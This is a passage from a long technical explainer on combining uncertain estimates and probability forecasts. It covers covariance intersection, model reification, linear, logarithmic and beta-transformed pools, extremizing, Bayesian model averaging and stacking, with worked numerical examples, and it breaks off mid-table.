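People usually know something about the correlation. If they know only that ρ is at most 0.5, they can use the weights for ρ = 0.5 and report 10.4 ± 2.0. This is safe because both weights are positive, so a lower correlation can only reduce the uncertainty. If the upper limit is 2/3 or higher, the safe choice is to use A alone.

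Split covariance intersection applies when each source's error can be split into an independent part and a part whose correlation with the other source is unknown. It divides the variances of the unknown parts by ω and 1 − ω, adds the independent variances, and then uses inverse-variance weighting. Suppose the unknown part has a variance of 3 in each source, and the independent part has a variance of 1 for A and 6 for B. The best ω is 6/7, which raises the two total variances to 4.5 and 27. The merged estimate is 10.4 ± 2.0, the same as for ρ = 0.5, because the covariance of the unknown parts can't exceed 3. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) examines the method's optimality and the case of correlated components.

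Inverse covariance intersection, which Noack, Sijs and colleagues introduced in 2017, assumes that the correlation arises because both estimates already include the same third estimate. The rule adds the precisions as if the sources were independent, then subtracts a bound on what they could have in common:

P⁻¹ = P_A⁻¹ + P_B⁻¹ − (ωP_A + (1 − ω)P_B)⁻¹

For the two cameras, this method gives variances of about (1.18, 1.18), between the 0.8 from assuming independence and the 1.6 from covariance intersection. For A and B it gives 10 ± 2 again, because all the information in B might already be included in A.

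The gain depends on where the correlation is assumed to come from. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, distinguish common information from common noise, and analyse sources that share an unknown noise. They consider the theory mature for sources whose correlation is completely unknown, but describe partial knowledge of the correlation as an active research area.

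### Fusing computer models in engineering

Aircraft designers may have a quick formula for drag and a slow simulation of the airflow. They often discard the quick result once they have the slow one. Allaire and Willcox proposed merging such models in a 2012 conference paper and developed the approach in *A Mathematical and Computational Framework for Multifidelity Design and Analysis* (2013). They treat each model's output as a measurement of the true value and apply Winkler's formula. They expect the errors to be correlated, because the models may use the same physics or have been calibrated on similar data.

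The variances come from experts, who see a model's output and give a range for the true value, such as 13 ± 3 for B. A conservative user treats the 3 as one standard deviation, while an aggressive user treats it as three, which makes the standard deviation 1. This choice changes the variance by a factor of nine. If B's standard deviation were 1, inverse-variance weighting would give 12.4 ± 0.9 instead of 10.9 ± 1.7, and covariance intersection would select B instead of A. Feldstein, Lazzara and colleagues also let the designer's confidence in each source influence the weights.

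Allaire and Willcox demonstrate their method on the wing of a high-altitude drone, aiming to minimise the fuel used on a fixed mission. In this example they assume that the models' outputs are independent, so it doesn't test how well the method handles correlation.

Kramer, Marques and colleagues (2017) use fusion to estimate the probability that a system fails. They use fast models to choose which conditions to simulate with a slow one, and each fast model leads to a different estimate of the failure probability. Merging these estimates gives a mean squared error no higher than that of any single estimate, so engineers don't need to work out which fast model is best for choosing the conditions. The variances are more reliable here than with expert opinion, because engineers can estimate them from the simulated samples.

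### Estimating correlation from disagreement

Engineers may have too few real measurements to estimate the correlation between two models' errors. Model reification, which Khatamsaz and Allaire (2021), in *A Comparison of Reification and Cokriging for Sequential Multi-Information Source Fusion*, trace to the 2012 paper and to Thomison and Allaire (2017), calculates it from the models' own outputs:

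1. Treat model A as if the truth were distributed around its value μ_A with variance σ_A².
2. Model B's error is then A's error plus the gap between the models, with a mean square of (μ_A − μ_B)² + σ_A².
3. The correlation is σ_A/√((μ_A − μ_B)² + σ_A²).
4. Repeat with B in the role of the truth, and average the two correlations, giving more weight to the one based on the model with the smaller variance.

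For the estimates 10 ± 2 and 13 ± 3, the two correlations are 0.55 and 0.71, and their weighted average is 0.60. Using this average gives a merged estimate of 10.2 ± 2.0.

The closer the models' values are, the higher the correlation this method gives. But, as with panels of experts, similar values need not mean correlated errors, so the method can give a much smaller uncertainty than agreement between two imprecise models justifies. If B's estimate were 11 ± 3, the estimated correlation would be 0.91 and the merged estimate 9.3 ± 1.7. If B's estimate were 10.3 ± 3, the merged estimate would be 9.5 ± 0.8, and if B's value equalled A's, the stated uncertainty would be zero.

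*Multi-Information Source Fusion and Optimization to Realize ICME* (Ghoreishi, Molkeri and colleagues, 2018) used the method to predict how fast a steel hardens under strain, relative to its strength. The steel consists of a hard and a soft phase. Three simple models of how these phases share the load assume equal strain, equal stress and equal work, respectively. A detailed simulation with 27,000 elements served as the ground truth. The table shows mean squared errors over the full range of compositions.

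| Where the models and the truth were sampled | Fused | Equal work | Equal strain | Equal stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine evenly spaced points | 0.11 | 13.29 | 17.23 | 193.66 |
| Seven points, mostly in one half of the range | 0.18 | 16.09 | 18.85 | 65.85 |
| Each model mainly in its own region | 1.31 | 6.38 | 15.67 | 178.48 |

The fused model was far more accurate than any single model, even at compositions where all three overestimated. However, Ghoreishi and colleagues set the variances by comparing each model with the true values at the sampled points, so the fused model had information that the individual models did not use. A curve fitted directly to the nine true values would have been a stricter benchmark.

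Their second experiment has a fairer comparison. They searched for the composition with the highest hardening rate, using the fused model to decide where to run the detailed simulation. The third run reached 16.69, close to the true maximum of 16.77. A search using only the detailed simulation needed more runs to get comparable results.

Khatamsaz and Allaire compared reification with cokriging, which predicts the truth as a scaled sum of the faster models plus a correction fitted to true values. In their test problems, reification was more accurate when the only information about the truth was expert opinion, and cokriging when true values were available. Noise in those values distorted cokriging's curve but had little effect on reification.

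They also tested both methods on the drag and lift of a standard wing section, using two flow simulators and 68 wind-tunnel measurements. Without any measurements to learn from, reification was better on drag and cokriging was slightly better on lift. With ten measurements, cokriging improved considerably on drag and slightly outperformed reification there too. The choice between the methods therefore depends mainly on whether measurements of the true values are available and how noisy they are.

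Reification can supply the correlation without observational data, but the variances still have to come from measurements or someone's judgement. A University of Maryland summary of related work overstates this when it says that reification removes the need for observational data.

### When the stated variances are wrong

All these rules assume the stated variances are accurate. Clemen and Winkler (1999) note in *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis* that experts are valuable in risk analysis because hard data are scarce, which also makes it difficult to check the experts' stated uncertainties.

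If both sources understate their standard deviations by the same factor, the weights are still right and only the merged uncertainty is too small. If the factors differ, the weights are wrong too. This would happen if the errors are independent and B correctly states a standard deviation of 3, but A states 2 when its true standard deviation is 4.

| Rule | Weight on A | Stated standard deviation | Actual standard deviation |
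|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weighting | 0.69 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Covariance intersection | 1.00 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Simple average | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Best weights, if A's true variance were known | 0.36 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Covariance intersection does worst, although it is the most conservative rule about correlation. Its guarantee holds only if neither source's stated uncertainty is too small, and when estimating a single number, it always picks the source with the smallest stated uncertainty. The simple average comes close to the best possible result because its weights don't depend on the stated uncertainties.

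When the covariance matrix is unknown, Allaire and Willcox recommend treating it as uncertain, with a prior distribution centred on an initial guess. The merged estimate then follows a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, and its variance grows with the disagreement between the sources. Suppose the initial guess consists of the stated variances and no correlation, and carries the weight of ten sources. The reports of 10 ± 2 and 13 ± 3 then merge to 10.9 ± 1.8, compared with 10.9 ± 1.7 when the covariances are treated as known. Reports of 10 ± 2 and 30 ± 3 merge to 16.2 ± 3.5, instead of 16.2 ± 1.7. This is an improvement, but both reports are still well over one standard deviation from the merged estimate, and the result doesn't show which source was overconfident.

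An overconfident merged estimate can also discourage people from collecting more data. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, note that the expected value of new information depends on the distribution that represents current knowledge. If this distribution is too narrow, people may wrongly conclude that another measurement isn't worth its cost.

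With a record of past reports, users can test the stated uncertainties. They divide each past error by the standard deviation the source stated at the time, square the results and average them. The average should be close to 1. If it is about 4 for source A, A's standard deviations should be twice as large, so its report becomes 10 ± 4. Inverse-variance weighting then gives 11.9 ± 2.4 instead of 10.9 ± 1.7.

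## How to merge whole probability distributions

Data fusion combines several values with standard deviations into one value with a standard deviation. Whole predictive distributions also have a shape, which can be lopsided or have two humps. Merging them requires choosing whether to average the models' probabilities, the logarithms of their densities or their quantiles. These choices give different results even for two normal distributions with equal weights.

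### Three pools

The linear pool is the weighted average of the models' densities:

f(y) = w₁f₁(y) + … + w_N f_N(y)

A linear pool is a weighted average of the forecasts' probability densities, with positive weights that sum to one. Averaging the cumulative probabilities with the same weights gives the same distribution. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has in effect published equal-weight linear pools for US output and inflation since 1968 (Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018, *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics*).

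The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities after raising each to the power of its weight, then rescales the result so that the total probability is one:

f(y) ∝ f₁(y)^w₁ × … × f_N(y)^w_N

If one model gives some outcome a density of zero, the logarithmic pool does too, however likely the other models make it.

Quantile averaging combines forecasts by averaging the models' quantiles at each probability level. For example, the combined median is the average of the models' medians, and the combined 90th percentile is the average of their 90th percentiles.

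Suppose model A forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and model B forecasts one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The table shows the results of merging them with equal weights. The last row is the result of multiplying the two densities, which would be correct if the models' errors were independent.

| | Mean | Variance | Central 90% interval | Chance of an outcome above 4 |
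|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | −1.64 to 1.64 | 0.003% |
| Model B | 2 | 4 | −1.29 to 5.29 | 15.9% |
| Linear pool | 1 | 3.5 | −1.54 to 4.56 | 7.9% |
| Quantile averaging | 1 | 2.25 | −1.47 to 3.47 | 2.3% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.4 | 1.6 | −1.68 to 2.48 | 0.2% |
| Product of densities | 0.4 | 0.8 | −1.07 to 1.87 | 0.003% |

For normal distributions, quantile averaging averages the means and the standard deviations. If forecast A has a standard deviation of 1 and forecast B has a standard deviation of 2, the combined standard deviation is 1.5. The logarithmic pool averages the precisions (1/variance), which are 1 and 1/4, to get 0.625, so its variance is 1/0.625 = 1.6. Its mean is closer to A's because A is more precise. Multiplying the densities adds the precisions instead of averaging them, which halves the variance to 0.8.

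The logarithmic pool and the quantile average are both normal here, but the linear pool peaks near 0.2 and has a long right tail. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) describes a case in which averaging the probabilities of two equally wide normal distributions produces two humps, while averaging their quantiles produces another normal distribution. With equal weights, the two humps appear once the centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Two humps make sense if one of the models is right and nobody knows which, but less sense if both are slightly off and the truth probably lies between them.

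For a yes-or-no event, the linear pool averages the probabilities and the logarithmic pool averages the log odds. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99 merge to 0.745 in the linear pool and 0.91 in the logarithmic pool. Quantile averaging has no useful counterpart for such events.

One reason to prefer a particular pool is that it is the distribution closest on average to its members, with distance measured by a proper score. Krüger (2024) proves in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* that the linear pool is closest under the CRPS or the Brier score. Under the log score, the logarithmic pool is closest, but this distance is asymmetric, and measuring it in the opposite direction makes the linear pool closest again.

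### Variance within models and between them

The linear pool's variance has two parts:

variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the pool's mean. The first part is the average variance within the models, and the second is the variance between their means, or disagreement. In the example, the within-model part is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The two means each lie 1 away from the pool's mean, so disagreement adds 1, for a total of 3.5.

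The variances from quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool ignore disagreement between the means. If B's mean were 20 instead of 2, they would still be 2.25 and 1.6, but the linear pool's variance would be 102.5. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) proves that for any distributions, the quantile average's variance is at most the average of the models' variances, which is at most the linear pool's variance.

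When only point forecasts are available, people often use disagreement to measure uncertainty. Aastveit and colleagues warn that it is only one component. How much it reveals depends on error correlation. If N unbiased models all have error variance σ² and every pair has error correlation ρ, the expected variance between their forecasts is

σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/N)

If ten models each have an error variance of 1, the expected variance of their forecasts around the simple average is 0.90 when the pairwise correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0, and 0.09 when ρ is 0.9. The error variance of the average is 0.10 in the first case and 0.91 in the second, so the average is less accurate when the models agree more closely.

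An error that all the models share moves every forecast by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the disagreement. This is why highly correlated models can agree closely and all be wrong. For a fixed set of models, disagreement may still rise and fall with uncertainty over time if the shared and separate errors tend to grow together. But the within-model variances have to account for the shared error.

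### Why pooling calibrated forecasts makes them too cautious

Suppose the models do account for it, and each one's stated variance equals its mean squared error. The linear pool's variance is the average of these variances plus the disagreement. By the ambiguity decomposition, the mean squared error of the pool's mean is that same average minus the disagreement. The pool therefore overstates its error by twice the expected disagreement. Krüger extends this result from squared error to the CRPS, the Brier score and several scores for forecasts of more than one quantity.

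The table shows the effect for two normal forecasts that each have an error variance of 1 and state it correctly.

| ρ | Actual error variance of the average | Linear pool | Quantile averaging or logarithmic pool | Product of densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

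Quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool give the same distribution here because the two variances are equal. That distribution is underconfident unless ρ = 1, though less so than the linear pool's. Multiplying the densities gives the right distribution only at ρ = 0 and an overconfident one otherwise. Krüger proves more generally that averaging the quantiles of calibrated forecasts also produces an underconfident, uncalibrated forecast.

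Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, established the best-known result of this kind, for probabilities of yes-or-no events. It has three premises:

1. Each forecast is calibrated.
2. The forecasts differ on at least some occasions.
3. The pool is a weighted average with fixed, positive weights that sum to one.

It follows that the pool is uncalibrated and not as sharp as it could be.

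The proof is short for the simple average p̄ of two forecasts, p₁ and p₂. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Since p₁ is calibrated, Y averages p₁ on the occasions when the forecast is p₁, so the covariance of p₁ and Y equals the variance of p₁. The same is true of p₂. The covariance of p̄ and Y is therefore (var p₁ + var p₂)/2. The variance of p̄, however, is

var p̄ = (var p₁ + var p₂)/2 − var(p₁ − p₂)/4

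Both forecasts have the same mean, the event's overall frequency. The last term is therefore positive unless the forecasts always coincide, which the second premise rules out. So the covariance of p̄ with Y is larger than the variance of p̄, whereas the two would be equal if p̄ were calibrated. A regression of outcomes on the pooled probability therefore has a slope above one. When the pooled probability rises by ten percentage points, the event's frequency rises by more than ten points on average, so the pool is too cautious.

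Two analysts forecast an event that happens half the time. Each has a clue that is right in 80% of cases, whether or not the event happens, and their clues err independently. Each gives a calibrated probability of 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the clue. When both give 0.8, the linear pool is also 0.8. But both clues point to the event in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the cases where it happens and in only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of those where it doesn't, so the event's actual probability is 64/68, or 94%.

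The theorem is about calibration, and a pool can be uncalibrated but still more accurate than its members. Each analyst's expected Brier score is 0.160, and the linear pool's is 0.131. The first premise also matters, because members' overconfidence can offset the underconfidence that pooling introduces.

### Recalibrating the pool with a beta distribution

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extends the theorem to whole distributions. It uses the probability integral transform (PIT), F(y), which is the probability that a forecast gave to outcomes no higher than the one that occurred. If a forecast is calibrated, its PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. If the distribution is too wide, outcomes fall near its centre too often and the PIT values cluster around one half. If it is too narrow, the PIT values cluster near 0 and 1.

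A linear pool's PIT value is the weighted average of its members' PIT values. When the members are calibrated but differ, each member's PIT value has a variance of 1/12, but these values are not perfectly correlated. Their average therefore has a variance below 1/12, which means the pool is too wide.

The beta-transformed linear pool corrects this by passing the pool's cumulative probabilities through the cumulative distribution function B of a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1:

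G(y) = B(w₁F₁(y) + … + w_N F_N(y); α, β)

If α = β = 1, the pool doesn't change. If α and β are equal and above 1, the function pushes probabilities away from one half and makes the pool narrower. With α = β = 1.5, a cumulative probability of 5% becomes 1.9% and one of 95% becomes 98.1%. For the two analysts, α = β = 3 turns 0.8 into 0.94 and 0.2 into 0.06 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, which is almost exactly right in all three cases. Unequal values of α and β can also shift the distribution to correct a bias.

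The spread-adjusted linear pool is simpler. It multiplies each member's width by a constant c before averaging and leaves each median unchanged. Members that are already calibrated need a c below 1.

Gneiting and Ranjan compared the pools in a simulation and on two sets of real data, one on temperature and one on S&P 500 returns. In the simulation, the outcome is the sum of one public piece of information, three private pieces and random noise. Each of three forecasters knows the public piece and one private piece, and gives the correct distribution of the outcome given those two pieces. The temperature forecasts predict the daily maximum at Seattle–Tacoma Airport two days ahead, based on eight runs of a regional weather model. The two S&P 500 forecasts come from a model of changing volatility and a model of how one day's return depends on the previous day's. The table shows mean log scores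 on test data, where lower is better.

| | Best member in hindsight | Linear pool | Spread-adjusted pool | Beta-transformed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1.992 | 1.922 | 1.892 | 1.886 |
| Maximum temperature | 2.041 | 2.010 | 1.961 | 1.960 |
| S&P 500 daily returns | −3.458 | −3.469 | −3.470 | −3.470 |

The linear pool beat the best member in all three tests, although it was too wide. Narrowing it improved it further in the first two. In the simulation, the typical standard deviation was 1.73 for the best member, 1.94 for the linear pool and 1.57 for the beta-transformed pool. Someone with all the information could forecast with a standard deviation of only 1, so recalibration recovers just part of what the forecasters collectively know.

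On the S&P 500, the linear pool gave one model 82% of the weight, and its distribution was only slightly too wide, so there was little to correct. A single model that merged the information by including both changing volatility and the dependence between days scored −3.473, slightly better than any of the pools.

With two parameters, the beta transform can always give the PIT values a variance of 1/12, but that variance doesn't guarantee that they are spread evenly. *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (2015) makes this point and replaces the single beta distribution with a mixture of several. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes the beta-transformed pool as producing calibrated forecasts, a stronger claim than Gneiting and Ranjan proved.

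Forecasters must also estimate α, β and the weights from past data. Gneiting and Ranjan accept that the plain linear pool may be the better choice when data are scarce. Trimming is another way to narrow the pool. The exterior-trimmed pool, from *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014), drops the forecasts with the lowest and highest means, which reduces the part of the variance that comes from disagreement between forecasts.

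### Extremizing

For yes-or-no events, forecasters often use a simpler correction called extremizing, which pushes the pooled probability away from one half. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* argues for doing so. A common version multiplies the log odds by a constant a:

log(p*/(1 − p*)) = a log(p̄/(1 − p̄))

where p̄ is the pooled probability and p* the extremized one. When both analysts give 0.8, the pooled odds are 4 to 1. Setting a = 2 squares them to 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%, the correct answer. The reason is that each analyst stopped at 0.8 because they had only one clue. Someone with both clues should be more confident than either.

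This reasoning fails if the analysts have the same clue. They then always agree, and when both give 0.8, the event happens 80% of the time. The theorem's second premise no longer holds, and the pool is already calibrated. Extremizing raises the pool's probability to 94% with no evidence for the increase. The table shows the expected Brier scores.

| | Single analyst | Linear pool | Extremized pool, a = 2 |
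|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clues | 0.160 | 0.131 | 0.118 |
| Same clue | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.180 |

When both analysts have the same clue, extremizing makes the pool worse than either analyst alone. If the second analyst copies the first one's clue half the time and has an independent clue otherwise, the correct probability when both give 0.8 is 86%, and the right value of a is 1.29. Both analysts report 0.8 in all these cases, so a single pair of reports isn't enough to determine how far to extremize. That requires either a record of past forecasts and outcomes or knowledge of where the forecasters got their information.

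Even when forecasters have entirely separate information, how far the combined probability should go beyond their individual forecasts depends on the form of that information. In an example from Gneiting and Ranjan, two forecasters each see one of two independent, normally distributed signals, s₁ and s₂, and give a calibrated probability. The event's probability given both signals is Φ(s₁ + s₂), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If both signals have a variance of 1 and both forecasters give 80%, the correct probability is 99%, compared with 94% for the analysts with separate clues.

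Pushing away from one half can also move the forecast for a rare event in the wrong direction. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time, and two forecasters with independent evidence each raise its probability to 30%. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 3.86, and applying both to the original odds of 1 to 9 gives a probability of 62%. Extremizing the pooled 30% with a = 2 would instead lower it to 16%. The correction should push the pooled probability away from the event's overall frequency, which is one half only in special cases.

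### Covariance intersection as a logarithmic pool

For normal distributions, the logarithmic pool is the same rule as covariance intersection. To see this, give A the weight ω and B the weight 1 − ω. The logarithm of a normal density is, up to a constant, −(y − μ)²/(2σ²), so the logarithm of the pool is

−½[ω(y − μ_A)²/σ_A² + (1 − ω)(y − μ_B)²/σ_B²] + constant

This is a quadratic function of y, so the pool is normal. The coefficient of y² gives its precision:

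1/P = ω/σ_A² + (1 − ω)/σ_B²

Completing the square gives its mean:

μ = P[ωμ_A/σ_A² + (1 − ω)μ_B/σ_B²]

These are the covariance intersection formulas for a single number. The same steps with vectors and covariance matrices give the matrix version. The logarithmic pool of normal forecasts therefore has the same guarantee against understating the merged error.

The guarantee relies on the weights summing to one. Multiplying N densities as if they were independent is equivalent to using weights that sum to N. Extremizing lies between these, and for normal forecasts we can calculate exactly how far to go. Suppose N unbiased models have equal error variance σ² and error correlation ρ, and all their weights are equal. If the weights sum to a, the pool's variance is σ²/a. It matches the actual error variance of the average when

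a = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This is the same as the equivalent number of independent models. At ρ = 1 it is 1, so no extremizing is needed.

### Pooling overconfident members

Models and experts often give distributions that are too narrow, so the linear pool's extra width can be an advantage. Wang and colleagues credit Hora (2004) with showing, in theory and with data, that a linear pool of overconfident forecasts may be better calibrated than the individual forecasts.

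How much the extra width helps depends on how much the models disagree, and therefore on ρ. Suppose each of ten models has an error variance of 1 but predicts a variance of only 0.25.

| ρ | Actual error variance of the average | Linear pool's variance | Variance from quantile averaging or logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

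When the correlation between the models' errors is ρ = 0.5, the linear pool's variance is somewhat too large, while the other two pools are badly overconfident. At ρ = 0.9, the linear pool is also badly overconfident because the models hardly disagree. When the errors are independent, all three pools are too cautious even though their members are overconfident, because averaging reduces the error by more than the members underestimate it.

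Cooke compared the pools on 49 studies in which experts had given distributions for quantities in their own field. The 530 experts had also assessed 580 quantities with known answers, so their calibration could be tested. Only 26% of the experts passed the test at the 5% level. The equal-weight linear pool failed it in 2 of the 49 studies and the quantile average in 28, including 15 even at the 0.1% level. Passing is weak evidence of calibration, since most studies had fewer than 20 quantities with known answers. The quantile averages were much more informative, which roughly means narrower, but in most studies this precision was not justified.

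For economic forecasts, however, quantile averaging outperformed the linear pool, both when the pool was underconfident and when it was overconfident. Lichtendahl and co-authors found this in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), using distributions for output growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They prove that the quantile average always has a smaller variance than the linear pool, so it can't correct overconfidence by being wider, but they argue that its shape can still make it the better forecast.

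The two studies may differ because the gap between the variances of the linear pool and the quantile average grows as forecasters' central estimates diverge. Experts assessing unfamiliar quantities can give distributions that barely overlap. Professional economic forecasters have highly correlated errors, so their disagreement adds less to the linear pool's variance. A better overall score also doesn't imply better calibration, because scoring rules reward sharpness too.

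### Recalibration that changes over time

A beta transform fitted once corrects the pool's average past miscalibration, so it can be wrong in a given period if the weights or the economy have changed. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, let the correction change after every outcome.

Recalibration passes the pool's cumulative probabilities through an increasing function τ, which may be a beta distribution function or something more flexible. This multiplies the pool's density at the outcome by τ′(u), the slope of τ at the PIT value u, and so adds log τ′(u) to the log score. With a beta transform and α = β = 1.5, the score rises by 0.24 if the outcome falls at the pool's median and drops by 0.59 if it falls at the 5th percentile. If the pool is too wide, outcomes near the median are common and the gains outweigh the losses. If the pool is already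 calibrated, the same transform worsens the log score by about 0.065 on average.

Wu and Griffin show that the best τ is the cumulative distribution function of the PIT values. The largest possible gain equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the distribution of the PIT values and a uniform distribution. A nearly calibrated pool therefore has little to gain from any correction, and a poorly chosen correction will make it worse.

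The current distribution of the PIT values is unknown, so the method learns it from past outcomes. After each outcome, it adjusts the parameters of τ in the direction that would have most improved the latest log score. These adjustments can respond to miscalibration only after it appears in the outcomes. A second version therefore adds a neural network that predicts part of the miscalibration from the shape of the current pooled distribution, which is known before the outcome.

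In simulations, a spline (a curve made of joined pieces) corrected PIT distributions with several humps, which a beta distribution can't represent. The neural network version gave the highest log score when the miscalibration switched between two or more patterns. Wu and Griffin also recalibrated combined forecasts of nine exchange rates and US inflation. The PIT values generally became more evenly distributed, but accuracy improved mainly where the original forecasts were poorly calibrated. Wu and Griffin also describe earlier work on wind power, in which van der Meer and colleagues (2024) updated a beta-transformed pool after each outcome and beat the best fixed combination chosen in hindsight.

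## How to set the weights on whole distributions

The weight on a model's distribution means different things in different methods. In Bayesian model averaging, it is the probability that the model is the true one. In an optimal prediction pool, it is the weight that would have given the mixture of densities its best past score. In Bayesian predictive synthesis, it is a regression coefficient, which can be negative. This section compares the three methods using the log density, log p(y), which is the log score with its sign reversed, so higher is better.

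### Bayesian model averaging

Suppose that exactly one of N models generated all the data, and that model k had a prior probability P(k) of being that model. Write p_k(y_t) for the density that model k gave to outcome y_t before it happened. By Bayes' rule, the weight on model k after T outcomes is

P(k) p_k(y₁) … p_k(y_T) / Σⱼ P(j) pⱼ(y₁) … pⱼ(y_T)

The combined forecast is a linear pool with these weights. If models A and B start with equal probabilities, the odds of A against B are exp(L_A − L_B), where L is a model's total log density so far. The table shows what happens when A's log density is higher by an average of 0.05 per observation.

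| Observations | Total lead | Odds in favour of A | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 100 | 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 200 | 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

A lead of 0.05 is small. It is the gap between two calibrated normal forecasts when one has an error variance about 10% higher than the other. The simple average of their point forecasts would beat the better model whenever the correlation between their errors is below about 0.9, yet Bayesian model averaging would give the weaker model almost no weight after 100 observations.

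Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls Bayesian model averaging "soft model selection" because the weights are spread out only while there is too little data to tell the models apart. In Minka's example, a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three overlapping circles, and each circle serves as one model of the class. A vote with equal weights classifies every point correctly, but Bayesian model averaging shifts its weight to the circle that fits slightly better than the others, so its accuracy falls as the data accumulate. Minka notes that this would happen even with error rates of 20% and 19.99%.

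The weights can also become extreme when no model is better. Suppose two models are equally good on average, and the difference between their log densities has a standard deviation of 0.5 per observation. After 400 independent observations, the total difference has a standard deviation of 10. In half of such cases, luck alone will favour one model by odds of more than 800 to 1.

These weights don't account for correlation between the models, because each depends only on the model's own record and its prior probability. The method needs no minimum amount of data, but the weights stay close to equal when the record is short, and one model ends up with nearly all the weight when it is long. Selecting one model is right if one of them is true, but Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, call the method flawed when none of them is.

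### Weights that maximise the past score

In 2007, Stephen Hall and James Mitchell proposed choosing the weights that maximise the past log density of the mixture itself:

Σₜ log(w₁p₁(y_t) + … + w_N p_N(y_t))

The weights must be non-negative and sum to one. Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, analyse this rule in detail. The sum is a concave function of the weights, so it has no false peaks, and a simple procedure finds the maximum:

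1. Record the density that each model gave to each past outcome, and start with equal weights.
2. For each outcome, calculate what share of the pool's density came from each model.
3. Average each model's shares over all the outcomes, and use these averages as the new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.

Model B can merit a positive weight even if model A has the better record. If all the weight is on A, moving a little to B changes the total log density in proportion to Σ(p_B/p_A − 1). B should therefore get some weight whenever the ratio of its density to A's averages more than 1.

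Suppose B gives half of A's density to nine outcomes out of ten, and ten times A's density to the tenth. A's mean log density is then 0.39 higher than B's. But the ratio of B's density to A's averages 1.45, and because that is above 1, B still gets a positive weight, which is exactly 0.1. The pool's mean log density is then 0.018 higher than A's, while with equal weights it would be 0.088 lower.

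The gain can be larger when the better model badly underestimates a tail. Geweke and Amisano's *Prediction with Misspecified Models* gives an example in which the better of two models assigns a probability below 0.1% to outcomes that occur about 5% of the time. Over 100 observations, its expected total log density is −269.1, against −307.5 for the other model. Bayesian model averaging would give the weaker model a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, but the optimal pool gives it a weight of 0.092 and reaches −230.3, compared with −225.3 for the true distribution.

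With three or more models, the optimal pool can exclude the best single model. In an example from *Optimal Prediction Pools*, model A gives a density of 0.4 to each of two outcomes, B gives 0.1 and 1.0, and C gives 1.0 and 0.1. A has the highest total log density, at −1.83 compared with −2.30 for each of the others. But an equal mixture of B and C gives both outcomes a density of 0.55, for a total of −1.20, and adding any of A would lower the total.

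These weights don't require an estimate of error correlation, because the joint record used to set them already shows whether the models did well on the same occasions. If two models are identical, only their combined weight matters, so duplicates don't gain influence as they do under equal weights. But the result is still a linear pool, so it is usually too wide if its members are calibrated.

### Stacking

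Yao and colleagues apply the same idea to data that need not be a time series. They score each observation with the density that a model gives it when fitted to all the others, because scoring models on the data used to fit them would favour those that overfit. Refitting every model once per observation would be slow, so they approximate these densities by reweighting draws from a single fit of each model. They then choose the weights that maximise the mixture's score. This method is called stacking, after an older method for point predictions, and works with any proper score.

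"Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions" recommends stacking over Bayesian model averaging, based on simulations and real data. For cases where computing time is short, it suggests a faster approximation that weights each model by its own leave-one-out score and uses resampling to keep the weights from becoming too extreme.

Yoo (2018) points out in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* that a mixture of models can't reproduce every true distribution. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent standard normal quantities, and each model describes only one of them. Every mixture of the two models then has a variance of 1, while the outcome has a variance of 2.

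### Results for share prices and the US economy

Geweke and Amisano tested optimal pools on daily S&P 500 returns over 7,324 trading days, from December 1976 to December 2005. They refitted six models on rolling samples of 1,250 days. Most of the models let volatility change over time, including versions of GARCH, in which today's volatility depends on recent volatility and recent surprises.

| Model | Total log density, relative to the best model | Place in optimal pool | Loss if removed from pool |
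|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH with heavy-tailed shocks | 0 | Largest weight | 15.5 |
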